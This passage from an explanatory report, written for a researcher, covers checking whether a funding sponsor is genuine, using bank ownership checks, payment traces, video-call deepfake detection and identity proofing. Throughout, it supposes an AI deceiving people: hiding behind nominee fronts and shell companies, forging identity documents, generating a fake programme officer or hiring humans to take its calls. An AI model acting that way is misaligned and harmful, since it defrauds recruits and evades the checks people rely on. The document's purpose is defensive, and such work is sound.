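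The ownership declaration is supposed to show who controls a company. ABA Banking Journal's *Demystifying beneficial ownership* (2022) describes American rules that require a bank to identify and verify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The woman owns all the shares, so she can name herself and use the passport the bank has already accepted. The bank would need evidence from outside the form to discover that someone else gives her orders.

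American banks have less of that evidence than Congress intended, because the Treasury no longer collects the names of American companies' owners. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Treasury had done nothing to address the resulting gaps. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026) includes the banking industry's complaint that banks can't do the work alone. The industry naturally wants the government to do more, but a bank does need something to compare a customer's declaration with.

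Owners can also deal with a bank through a professional. In older guidance, FinCEN's *Potential Money Laundering Risks Related to Shell Companies* describes lawyers and accountants who open an account for a shell company and pass on instructions without naming the owners. Banks that now ask about owners should refuse such an arrangement, but it could still get through if the professional lies or the bank accepts the wrong person's passport.

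The bank may then ask about the source of the foundation's funds. If a nominee has an ordinary salary and the foundation plans to give away $500,000 a year, she has to name a donor, and the bank can ask how the donor became rich. An invented donor would need a false account of that wealth, with documents to support it. A foundation that begins with a few small grants might not face these questions.

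Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. In an alert on deepfakes and fraud, FinCEN (2024) lists several signs that should make a bank look again:

- someone logs in from an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile
- several similar accounts seem to act together
- a new account makes many rapid transactions
- money leaves as soon as it arrives, by a route that is hard to reverse

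An AI that ran the foundation's account from a rented server might trigger the first of these, and one that ran twenty foundations might trigger the second. But an account that receives a donation every quarter and pays a few scientists looks like the account of a small foundation.

If the bank becomes suspicious, it is unlikely to tell the researcher. Many countries forbid banks to tip off a customer they have reported, and she isn't even the customer. So a payment that arrives without trouble doesn't show that the bank is satisfied.

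### Twelve companies and 5,000 banks

Banks are supposed to take a risk-based approach, asking more of customers who seem more likely to be laundering money. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) tested whether they do in *Behavioral Institutionalism*. The three had earlier posed as customers who wanted shell companies. This time they set up twelve companies and asked 12,000 firms for bank accounts. About 5,000 were banks listed by SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international transfers. The other 7,000 were intermediaries that form companies and often arrange accounts for them.

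The emails to banks were truthful. A research assistant wrote under their real name on behalf of a real consultancy owned by one of the three professors. The assistant asked what an account would cost, how long it would take to open and which documents the bank would need. The team varied where the company was registered and whether it reported $500,000, $3 million or $30 million of business over five years. Half of the emails contained extra sentences, for example about the penalties for breaking the rules or the owner's wish for secrecy.

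Banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. Caution probably doesn't explain most of the non-replies, because about 75% of the banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry sent beforehand. When the team tried to telephone 95 of the banks that had ignored the enquiry, more than three-quarters were unreachable.

The table compares the banks' replies with their replies to the standard companies, which were registered in Australia and New Zealand. It leaves out differences small enough to be due to chance.

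| What the team varied | What it might suggest to a bank | Difference from the standard companies |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in Pakistan | Terrorist financing | More silence and refusals, fewer offers of any kind |
| Owner demands secrecy | Something to hide | More refusals, fewer offers of any kind, perhaps more silence |
| Registered in the British Virgin Islands or Seychelles | Tax evasion | More silence, fewer offers that required the owner's identification |
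| Registered in Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh | Corruption | More silence |
| Registered in the United States or Britain | No special risk | More silence |
| More business | Higher fees | None |

Before the experiment, 116 scholars of international political economy had predicted many more and much larger differences. Risk assessment is also an unlikely explanation for the extra silence, since American and British companies also encountered it. When banks did react to a risky customer, they tended to turn the customer away instead of asking for more proof. Findley and colleagues think bank staff follow scripts, applying the same standard procedures to nearly everyone. Greed seems a less likely explanation, because a company with $30 million of business fared no better than one with $500,000.

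Criticism of the banks has softened over time. The 2021 draft calls them "remarkably insensitive to risk", and ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) relays the conclusion that the risk-based system is broken. In *Banking bad?*, a summary of the peer-reviewed version, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) write that banks "only marginally differentiated", if at all. The description they published with their data is milder still, calling banks "moderately responsive to risk", though with small effects. That seems the fairest reading, since banks did treat the Pakistani companies and the demand for secrecy differently.

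The draft from January 2021 finds the intermediaries even less sensitive to risk than banks, but an abstract for a talk by Nielson (2021) two months later describes them as more sensitive.

About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the owner's. The assistant who wrote the emails didn't own the company, so these firms seemed ready to accept a representative's passport. This bears directly on the woman in Leeds, because a sponsor who hires a front needs only one bank to make this mistake and may be able to write to thousands.

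The owner in the experiment was a real professor with real research grants, so the experiment measured what banks asked for, not whether they would have noticed a lie. Banks that replied with a list of documents had not yet opened an account, and some might have asked for more once they received an application. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) describes the original plan to open some of the accounts, send money between them and have someone visit banks in person, which would test the later stages of the check.

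### Whether the checks have improved

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 18,710 emails to intermediaries. More than two-thirds were requests for bank accounts, and the rest were requests for shell companies. The share that led to an offer without proper identification is given as 4% in the text but 7.3% in a table. A customer would have needed between 14 and 23 emails, on average, to get such an offer.

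The emails about shell companies repeated an experiment the team had run a decade earlier. The share that led to an offer that required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. The team used a new list of providers the second time, so the small rise may mean nothing, but the results give no sign that ten years of new rules had made providers more careful. The paper also quotes the president of the FATF, who said in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers "take a basic tick-box approach".

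British regulators found similar habits in 2011. According to the survey that Findley and colleagues cite, a third of banks failed to establish who really owned a company even where the risk of money laundering was very high. Some banks excused missing checks by saying the customer was "very nice". Many banks have since paid large fines, so the proportion may well have fallen. The excuse still matters because a sponsor can hire a pleasant person as a front.

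### Generated documents and faces

An AI that had not hired a person to act as its front would need forged identity documents to pass a bank's first checks. Criminals have already used AI tools to do this. FinCEN reports that from 2023 American financial institutions increasingly suspected deepfakes in fraud cases. Criminals had altered or generated pictures of driving licences and passports. Some had combined generated images with stolen or invented personal details to create synthetic identities, which match no real person. FinCEN found that criminals had opened accounts under some of these identities and used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds.

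FinCEN's alert shows that the method has worked but not how often, since it gives no number of accounts and no success rate. The institutions only suspected that AI had produced the documents, and FinCEN's data would not include fake customers whom nobody suspected.

According to FinCEN, banks commonly caught the forgeries when they reviewed a customer's account-opening documents a second time. A reverse image search might show that the photograph came from an online gallery of generated faces. In other cases, unusual activity on the account led the bank back to the documents. By then the account was open and money may have passed through it. A sponsor that needs to pay only one researcher, once, could do so before the second review.

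FinCEN recommends live checks by audio or video. It concedes that criminals can generate answers to the prompts, but expects inconsistencies to expose some of them. Applicants with false identities may also try to avoid the check, for instance by complaining of repeated technical faults or asking to switch to another way of communicating. These excuses are a useful warning even when the fake video looks convincing.

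Firms that sell identity checks publish figures on deepfakes, but they profit from alarm and often don't explain how they counted, so their figures still need testing. The best evidence would come from tests in which the examiners know which documents are false. FinCEN mentions a Department of Homeland Security programme of this kind, which checks how well commercial products detect fake documents, match selfies and recognise a live person.

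FinCEN's cases show that forged documents were enough to pass some banks' checks. They don't prove that an AI could do the same alone, because the human criminals behind them could choose the best of many images and try another bank when one refused. The models in RepliBench failed a much simpler version of the task in early 2025. A current model would have better images to work with, and nothing FinCEN describes requires a human at every step.

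### What the researcher can read from the payment

Her bank statement will show the payer's name and usually a reference. For a transfer from abroad, her bank can often tell her which bank and country it came from. Before she accepts the contract, she should ask the officer for the payer's name and the country the payments will come from, and keep the answer. A payment that contradicts something the officer wrote is better evidence than one that only seems odd.

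The payer's name should match the name of the other party to the contract. If the contract is with the foundation and the money comes from a private person, as it did for many of the recruits in the Five Eyes bulletin, the researcher should ask who that person is. A different name can be innocent, since small charities sometimes use a larger one to handle their money and many employers use payroll companies. Such a payer has its own website and telephone number, so she can contact it and ask whether it acts for the foundation.

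A payment from a company in an unrelated business is harder to explain than one from a payroll firm, which has a reason to pay strangers on a client's behalf. American prosecutors say that a car-parts company paid one of Tenet's founders, but car-parts dealers don't normally fund political videos or reviews of water chemistry. The researcher can look up the payer in a company register in a few minutes and ask the same questions about it that she asked about the foundation.

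The country of the account is weaker evidence. A London foundation may bank in Switzerland because its donor does. But if the foundation says its donor is in Geneva and the money comes from a third country that nobody has mentioned, the recipient should ask why. The answer should name a person or office that the recipient can check.

Even when everything matches, she may not know who controls the company, because a shell company can hold an account in exactly the name on the contract. Findley and colleagues point out that if the bank doesn't know the real person behind the company, the account is in effect anonymous. She can then trace the name on the statement only back to the register entry and the woman in Leeds.

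Even a real person's name may be misleading. *Follow the Money* (2026), a report on scams by the campaign group Consumer Federation of America, notes that criminals take over existing bank accounts as well as opening new ones. The named payer may therefore be a victim who has never heard of the foundation. If the researcher refuses the money, she should ask her own bank to return it. She should not forward it to another account that the officer suggests, because she would be moving somebody else's money for a stranger.

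Her bank is also the right place to report a suspicious payment. She can't see the foundation's file, but her bank can contact the bank that sent the money. A complaint gives the sending bank a reason to recheck the documents used to open the account, and such rechecks have exposed many forgeries.

### Payments that avoid the bank

Cryptocurrency bypasses the bank's identity check. Anyone, including an AI, can hold it without showing identification, and the researcher receives payment from a string of letters and numbers with no name attached. The transfers are often on a public ledger, so an investigator may be able to trace them, but most recruits could not. Some honest donors prefer to pay this way. But if the foundation claims to have a bank account in London and will pay only in cryptocurrency, the researcher lacks even the modest assurance that a bank once checked someone's identity.

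The Consumer Federation of America observes that cryptocurrency suits criminals well, yet they still open or take over bank accounts. One likely reason is that most people want to be paid in money they can spend at a shop. A sponsor with only cryptocurrency has to find recruits who will accept it or someone who will exchange it.

A sponsor can avoid opening an account by paying through a helper's account, sending cash or hiring through a labour platform. Each brings in someone who has to show identification or appear in person. The helper's bank has the helper's passport on file. A person has to hand over the cash or post it, and the platform holds the details of whichever card paid for the job. Police with a court order could start from any of these, but they would still have to trace the sponsor through the helper, who may know only an email address.

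In many countries, exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money must identify their customers. If the researcher accepts cryptocurrency from the foundation and sells it, the exchange checks her identity, not the foundation's. It asks for her passport, compares her face with the photo and may ask where the funds came from. She can only repeat what the officer told her. Her name may then be the only verified one in the chain of payments, and the first the police find if the money was stolen.

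## Testing the sponsor on a video or voice call

The researcher may have checked a name, a register entry and a bank transfer without hearing anyone speak, so a natural next step is to ask the programme officer for a call. Until a few years ago, a video call was good evidence that the caller was human, because no software could produce a talking face that answered questions in real time. If the researcher already knew the caller's face, the call was also fair evidence of identity. It never showed who controlled a foundation or whom the officer worked for. For example, one of the Tenet commentators had a call with "Eduard Grigoriann", an investor who prosecutors say did not exist.

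### What can take the officer's place on a call

Live face replacement puts one person's face over another's. The person on camera still hears and answers the questions, and the software changes only how he looks. Voice cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice, either by converting an impostor's speech as he talks or by reading out text. A fully generated speaker has no human behind it. A language model generates the words, a speech system turns them into audio, and on a video call another system animates a face to match.

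An AI must either generate the whole speaker, because it has no face or voice of its own to alter, or find a human to take the call. Much of the research on fake calls assumes a human impostor, so its findings may not all apply to a fully generated speaker. For example, a test that looks for the seam between a real head and a face swapped onto it may not detect a face that is entirely generated.

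The researcher has also never met the officer, so an invented officer only has to look and sound like a real person, whereas someone impersonating her head of department would have to match his face and voice.

### How well people recognise synthetic faces and voices

The older experiments mostly used still photographs, and their results vary widely. *What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises several. In the largest, 50,444 people recognised 76% of the synthetic pictures and 74% of the authentic ones. In another, untrained participants judged only 48.2% of faces correctly, slightly below chance, and training on the flaws of generated images raised this to 59%. A study of 3,002 people in several countries also found accuracy just below 50% for images. The kinds of pictures used probably explain part of the gap, since the largest study included full-length and group shots, which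 give a generator more room for mistakes than portraits do. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which reviews nine studies of photorealistic faces, finds that untrained people often perform near chance. The officer's profile picture is a portrait, so the lower figures are the better guide.

People seem to do somewhat better with video and speech. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested people on recorded videos, half of which were deepfakes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants watched clips and judged whether the speaker was the person named. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) used recorded speech from a wide range of generators. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used recorded conversations between a person and either another person or an AI voice system. The developers of *Avatar V* (2026), a system that generates video of a person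 talking, showed raters a generated video beside a genuine recording and asked which was real.

| Experiment | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 people, 780 judgments | Right about 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | 24 people | Right about 81% of clips |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | 1,768 people | Median accuracy about 67%; 72% for self-rated computer experts |
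| Li and colleagues | 397 people, 2,968 judgments | Took AI systems for human 7–31% of the time, and real English speakers 87% |
| *Avatar V* | Three raters for each pair of videos | Picked the real video 77.8% of the time |

The *Avatar V* result is relevant to a sponsor with no human behind it, though the developers were testing their own product. *Avatar V* also reports that in 61.1% of cases at least one of the three raters chose the generated video. That figure is high partly because it counts a case even if only one rater was wrong. If each rater is wrong 22% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three will be wrong in about 53% of cases. The researcher's task may be harder than the raters', however, because they had the genuine recording for comparison and the researcher would see only the officer.

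Li and colleagues ran the experiment most like a conversation with an AI sponsor. Their 28 speakers talked to nine voice systems about everyday topics for 20 to 60 seconds, often after giving the system a human role, such as a friend back from a holiday. Listeners then judged from the recordings whether the second speaker was a machine. None of the nine systems came close to passing for human half the time. Their answers made sense, and they remembered what the other speaker had said about as well as people do. Mechanical rhythm, weak stress on important words and a lack of fillers such as "um" gave them away. Sensible answers would therefore give a researcher little evidence that the officer is human.

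The nine systems date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers built them to be assistants, not to pass as human. Newer systems may well have lost some of these faults. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) suggests that the faults are already an unreliable guide. Its participants did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones in recordings of scam calls. They often accepted AI voices that hesitated and breathed, and they rejected some human voices for sounding flat or too polished.

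A familiar voice is weak evidence that a sponsor is somebody the researcher knows. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a cloned voice and the original for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a generated voice as AI only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that a speaker's friends would do better, but it tested only listeners who were unfamiliar with the voices.

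People also judge their own performance badly. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people detected both fake faces and fake voices better than chance, but that skill at one did not carry over to the other. The researcher therefore can't assume that a colleague who is good at spotting fake faces will also be good at spotting a fake voice on the phone.

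### Suspicion of genuine callers

A researcher who has read about deepfakes may instead mistake a human sponsor for an AI. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, people identified genuine recordings less accurately than most kinds of fake. Li and colleagues' listeners mistook real English speakers for machines 13% of the time and real Chinese speakers 30% of the time.

These false alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where most callers are genuine. Suppose that one programme officer in a hundred is synthetic and that the researcher spots fakes as well as the average participant who watched the recorded videos. In 1,000 calls she would meet 10 fakes and suspect roughly 7 of them. She would also suspect roughly 208 of the 990 genuine officers, so only about 3% of the officers she suspected would be fake. A feeling that something is wrong with a face is therefore a good reason to run another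 check before deciding whether to turn down a grant.

### Why a recorded clip differs from a call

In some respects a live call should be easier to judge than a recording, because the researcher can interrupt, change the subject or ask the officer to explain something again. Li and colleagues' listeners could do none of this. The team had also evened out the pauses and removed many of the human conversations in which speakers interrupted each other, because many of the AI systems could not imitate interruptions. Both steps made the comparison fairer but removed clues that a person on a live call might notice.

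In other respects, a fake is harder to spot on a call than in an experiment. Participants in an experiment know that some of the clips are fake, and their only task is to spot them, while the researcher on a call is thinking about the contract. A poor connection also gives an innocent explanation for a blurred mouth or a delayed answer. The FBI made this point in November 2026, warning that a deepfake "only needs to be good enough to pass as webcam video" (quoted in Biometric Update's *North Korean hackers steal faces for crypto fraud and cyberattacks*).

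Experiments with live calls are much rarer than experiments with clips. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), participants spoke by telephone with an AI system and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. About 6% then rated it indistinguishable from a human, and about 40% rated it mostly human-like. Knowing it was an AI probably lowered these ratings, and voice systems have improved since 2024. The experiment tested only voice, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a generated face in a live conversation.

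### Software that judges the caller

The researcher could use a program to judge whether the sponsor on the call is human. Li and colleagues tested nine general-purpose AI models on this task and found them unreliable. They then built a specialised judge, which rates a conversation on 18 features, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and combines the ratings into a verdict. They trained it on 1,056 conversations and report strong results on others from the same collection. These results are encouraging, but a detector trained on existing systems can miss the features of a system released next year. A seller's accuracy figure means little unless the test included fakes from generators absent from the detector's training data.

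Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) propose another check in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, which is to estimate where on the screen the caller is looking. People's eyes move in regular ways during conversation, and they argue that deepfakes cannot imitate this, though claims about what deepfakes cannot do tend to go out of date quickly. The method is meant to catch a person at a screen who is using a deepfaked face. A fully generated speaker isn't looking at a screen, so its gaze might look wrong too, unless its makers trained it on recordings of real calls.

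If a detector flags the officer as fake, the researcher should treat the result much like her own suspicion and check further. A result of "genuine" adds little evidence that the sponsor is human, and a real person hired to appear on an AI's behalf would correctly get the same result.

### The North Korean remote workers

The largest real-world test of video interviews is a fraud in which North Korea places technology workers in remote jobs abroad under other people's names and takes most of their pay. American officials estimate that it brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to CBS News' *U.S. imposes sanctions over North Korean scheme to use remote workers*.

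On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in cases affecting more than 70 American companies. It also reported two arrests, operations at more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. A laptop farm is a home where a local helper keeps employers' computers so that a worker abroad can use them and appear to be in the United States. Prosecutors allege that the two arrested Americans helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026). It is not known how many others there are, but *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* (Volz) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company that worked with the FBI, identified two new cases a day on average in September.

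In April 2026 a Boston court sentenced two Americans to about nine and nearly eight years in prison for helping North Korean tech workers get jobs at more than 100 companies. The group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, according to Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026), and used shell companies to make the workers look like employees of American businesses. Employers that trust a staffing agency's background check don't run their own, and a security researcher quoted in Lyngaas's *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (2026) says that agencies increasingly vouch for such workers without knowing who they are.

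### Four interviews at KnowBe4

KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to recognise cyberattacks, hired a fake IT worker from North Korea in 2024 and published an account of its mistakes. Sjouwerman (2024) reports in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* that the company interviewed the applicant four times by video and confirmed that he matched the photograph on his application. It also checked his references and ran a background check, which came back clear because he was using a real American's identity.

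The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. Sjouwerman's account does not describe the video as fake, so a real man probably attended all four interviews, and the photograph was probably altered to match his face. Comparing the photograph with the video could show only that the faces matched. In TechRadar's *North Korean spy successfully managed to infiltrate cyber security training firm*, the company's security chief said it was uncertain whether the identity's real owner was a victim or had lent it.

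KnowBe4 caught him because the laptop it sent him began loading malicious software on arrival, triggering an alert from the company's security program. When staff tried to get him on a call, he said he was unavailable and then stopped replying. Staff isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alert. Sjouwerman recommends that other employers not rely on references by email alone, and that they ask applicants on camera about the work they are doing.

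Another employer hired a remote worker on 15 August 2025 and dismissed him ten days later because he kept logging in from China, according to The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026). Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an FBI official said the bureau had just found a North Korean working remotely for the US government.

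These cases show that an impostor can pass several interviews in a row, and that employers found the decisive evidence elsewhere. They can't show how often a video interview fails, because a company that turns away a suspicious applicant rarely makes the news. The researcher is in a weaker position than an employer, who can demand documents, hold four interviews and monitor the laptop. She can ask the officer for a call, but the officer may decide how long it lasts.

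The North Korean IT worker scheme also shows where an AI might find a human to take its calls. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint alert from several governments relayed by the FBI's complaints centre, IC3, reports that the workers increasingly use other people to attend job interviews and even to meet employers. Some are freelancers, often from India, Pakistan or Nigeria, who interview in place of the person who will do the job, according to Fakti.bg's *FBI*, a report on an FBI notice of October 2026.

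One warning sign in the alert, that several people may operate a single account, applies well to a sponsor. The person on the call can then change with the time of day. The researcher can ask for a second call a week later, at a different hour, and mention something that she and the officer discussed only out loud. A real officer may have forgotten the discussion, but she should be the same woman who was on the first call.

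### Familiar faces

US Senator Ben Cardin had met Dmytro Kuleba before. In September 2024, Cardin's office received an email that seemed to come from Kuleba, who had recently stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, and the office arranged a video call. Punchbowl News, which first reported the incident, says the call was on Zoom. A notice from the Senate's security office, quoted by SecurityWeek, described the caller as "consistent in appearance and sound to past encounters".

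The caller posing as Kuleba aroused suspicion by demanding to know whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russian territory, then pressing him about the coming American election. Cardin and his staff ended the call and asked the State Department, which confirmed that the man was not Kuleba, as Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator* reports. They caught him because he was too impatient to hold back these questions. A false programme officer who wants a review of water chemistry can spend the whole first call on that subject without asking anything suspicious.

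Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said that the others on the call were deepfakes. The employee had doubted the message that invited him, but the call convinced him, and he discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. Several familiar faces persuaded him where one might not have, although the same fraudsters could fake any number of them.

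In a fraud that the FBI calls FaceStealer, North Korean hackers take over a person's messaging accounts, invite that person's contacts to a meeting and play a secretly recorded webcam video of the person. The fraud doesn't need AI-generated video. Help Net Security's *Stolen webcam clips of 900+ victims* (2026) puts the thefts at more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The FBI seized more than 900 of the recordings. One target, who maintained a widely used software library, recognised at least one of the people on his call. The hackers have begun to add deepfakes of well-known figures in the industry, but Biometric Update reports that genuine recordings remain their main method.

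Because a recording can't answer questions, the hackers blame a fault with the sound and offer a "repair" that installs malicious software. The target sees people he knows but never has a conversation with any of them. The FBI advises people to leave their own camera off until they can see, hear and talk with whoever invited them, and never to run a program or paste in code to fix a meeting. If the programme officer appears on screen but replies only in the chat window, the researcher should hang up.

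### What to ask for

If the officer appears on the call and answers the questions sensibly, the researcher can make four further requests that rely on different kinds of evidence.

She can ask the sponsor to do an unexpected physical task, such as turning sideways or repeating a sentence in a happy voice, which researchers call challenge-response. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes a version for telephone calls, D-CAPTCHA, in which the task is easy for a person but hard for software that changes a voice in real time. Software then checks whether the caller did the task, whether the voice stayed the same, and whether the audio is distorted. The tasks made existing audio detectors significantly more accurate. *PITCH* (2024) extends the idea to a much larger set of fake audio. It also describes Gotcha, an earlier system that tried eight tasks on video.

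Such tests may soon stop working. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* attributes deepfakes' difficulty with them to limits of the technology at the time, and each new generator may remove some of those limits. The tests also targeted impostors who alter a live human voice or face, so they provide less evidence about a fully generated speaker. If an officer completes the task, the researcher has modest evidence that the officer is human. Refusal is also only modest evidence of an AI, since a real officer may think the request silly.

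The researcher can also ask a question that only the real person could answer. This works best between people who share memories they never wrote down. The FaceStealer hackers had read their victims' messages and could refer to past business, so asking about a detail from an old email would not have stopped them. The researcher shares no memories with the officer, but a former colleague at the water charity might. The researcher could also ask the officer who ran the charity's laboratory when the officer worked there, then check the answer with the charity. Questions about chemistry are much less useful, because a language model may answer them better than a genuine programme officer would.

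She can also end the call and make an independent call-back, as she would to check the officer's career. A call-back settled the matter for Cardin. It also exposed the fraud at Arup, but too late to stop the transfers. Better generators will hardly weaken this check, because it doesn't depend on spotting flaws in the fake. But she has to reach somebody outside the foundation, because if the foundation is fake, whoever answers its phone will confirm everything.

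Device-based verification uses a technical signal, such as a confirmed phone number or a login from a known device, to show where a call comes from. *Can You Tell It's AI?* recommends moving toward this kind of check because listeners can no longer trust their ears. But the signal only identifies an account or a machine, and someone else may be using it. The FaceStealer invitations came from the contacts' real accounts, and the North Korean workers used laptops that their employers had sent out. If the researcher has never dealt with the officer before, a verified number shows only that somebody registered it.

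| Request | Callers it can expose | Best support | How quickly it may date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected physical task | Recordings, altered faces and voices, perhaps generated speakers | Laboratory tests, mainly on voice calls | Within a generation or two of generators |
| Question only the real person could answer | Impostors without the person's memories or messages | Reasoning; FaceStealer shows how stolen messages weaken it | Slowly, unless the answer leaks |
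| Call-back on an independent number | Anyone who borrows a real person's name | The Cardin and Arup cases | Slowly |
| Device-based verification | Strangers who use a known person's name from a new account | Reasoning; hijacked accounts and laptop farms show its limits | Slowly, as long as the owner keeps control of the device |

None of these requests would expose a hired front who uses her own name. She can turn sideways, remember the laboratory head at the charity and answer when the researcher rings back. The researcher can instead ask her the questions for a nominee about who gives the instructions, and ask for that person to join the call at once. If the donor joins, he is also a caller supplied by the sponsor, so the researcher needs an independent number for him too.

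## Meeting in person

The officer has passed the video call, so the researcher suggests meeting for lunch. Software that can show a face on a screen still can't come to a restaurant. If a woman walks in and shakes hands, the researcher knows that a human being has come, and better video generators won't make that less certain.

### What attendance proves

An AI can't attend a meeting in person, but a human could attend on its behalf, so a meeting doesn't prove that the sponsor is human. A real man came to lunch with Citizen Lab's researcher on behalf of a company that didn't exist. Of the four claims in the officer's email, lunch settles personhood and provides some evidence of identity. The researcher learns little about who controls the foundation or whom her guest works for, unless she asks and can check the answers.

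It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a sponsor that has to meet researchers in person can't deceive nearly as many of them at once. An AI can write to a thousand researchers in an afternoon, but every lunch takes a person, a journey and several hours. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, applies similar reasoning to the post. Its *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* lets an organisation check an applicant by posting a code to a confirmed home address, partly because this deters large-scale attacks. NIST acknowledges that a relative could still intercept the letter. Similarly, a sponsor interested in only one researcher could still send someone to lunch.

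### Identity proofing under supervision

Identity proofing is how an organisation establishes who an applicant is before giving them an account or credential. The current American standard, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025, part of the SP 800-63-4 set), defines three levels of assurance. Applicants may prove their identity online at the lower two levels, but at the highest they have to go to a site the organisation controls, and a trained agent has to attend the session.

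The applicant brings documents, which NIST grades by strength. One top-grade document is enough, and an electronic passport can qualify. Otherwise the applicant needs two middle-grade documents, or one middle-grade document and a weaker one, such as an employee card. The agent or a scanner looks for signs of forgery. If a document carries a digital signature, the organisation can verify the signature instead. The organisation also confirms the applicant's name and other details, including a government-issued number, with an authoritative source or through the signature.

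The agent or a program then compares the applicant with the document, usually by the face. The organisation also takes a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, and keeps it to check later whether the same person has come back. An agent in the same room has to look for putty, glue or other unnatural material where the sample is taken. Agents also learn to recognise signs that somebody is manipulating or coercing the applicant, and they need a discreet way to report suspected fraud. Afterwards the organisation sends a notice to the applicant's confirmed address, preferably by post, which might alert a person whose identity somebody else has used.

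NIST also lets the agent attend by video, through a kiosk that the organisation controls. The organisation owns the camera and scanners, protects them from tampering and has technicians inspect them. The kiosk is more trustworthy than the researcher's video call because the applicant has to be physically in front of the organisation's equipment. On the researcher's call, the officer supplies the camera and could feed it anything.

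The researcher can't require a programme officer to go through any of this. Her own checks are less strict, but she can ask questions that a proofing agent has no reason to ask.

| | Highest-level proofing | Lunch | Visit to the foundation's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the setting | The organisation running the check | Whoever chose the restaurant | The foundation |
| Documents | Tests for forgery, and a check against an authoritative source or digital signature | At most, a look at a passport | At most, a look at a passport |
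| Record of the person | A biometric sample | The researcher's notes | The researcher's notes and the names of other staff |
| Whom the person works for | Not part of the check | The researcher can ask | The researcher can ask, and can also ask staff and neighbours |

Someone hired as a front who uses her own name would pass even the highest level of identity check, as she would at a bank. The agent's training might help if someone had forced her to come, but a willing and well-paid applicant may show no sign of coercion.

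### A full day in the office

Employers can require a longer meeting than a lunch. Dawid Moczadło, co-founder of the data-security company Vidoc Security Lab, once interviewed an applicant on Zoom whose skin seemed to change shade as he moved. Moczadło asked him to hold a hand in front of his face, and the applicant refused. Morse (2025), in *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters*, reports that Moczadło now pays candidates to spend at least one full day in the company's office before he hires them. He acknowledges that not everyone can afford to do this, and one company's policy doesn't show that the practice is common.

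The cost depends on when the employer asks for the visit. Pindrop, another security company, advertised for a senior developer and concluded that about 100 of the 827 applications came from people with fake identities. Pindrop sells tools for detecting fraud, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. But even an employer with that many fake applicants could limit travel costs by checking most applicants remotely and inviting only the last two or three.

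Requiring a day on site rules out an applicant who is really in another country and using an altered face. He could send an accomplice, but the accomplice would need enough skill to do the job for a day in front of people who know how to do it, and that skill is harder to obtain than someone else's passport.

The researcher could also ask to spend a day at the foundation's office. A false sponsor can rent a room for the day, but it would need people to answer the telephone and talk about grants without contradicting one another. Any of them could later tell someone about the strange job. If the office is abroad, though, she shouldn't let a sponsor she hasn't yet checked pay for the trip.

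### A genuine passport and somebody else's work

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American from Maryland, could have passed almost any identity check. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, a conspirator in Shenyang, China, sent a Virginia technology company a résumé in Vong's name in January 2023. The résumé was for a software developer job that required American citizenship. Vong was a citizen, but he didn't have the bachelor's degree or the 16 years of experience that the résumé listed. Fortune describes him as a nail salon employee.

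In March, Vong had an online interview with the company's chief executive and showed his own Maryland driving licence and passport. The company hired him to work on a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on software that government agencies used to manage sensitive information about national defence. It sent him a laptop, and he installed a program that let the man in Shenyang use it from China. That man, who prosecutors think was probably North Korean, did the work until July. The company paid Vong more than $28,000, and he sent part of it abroad.

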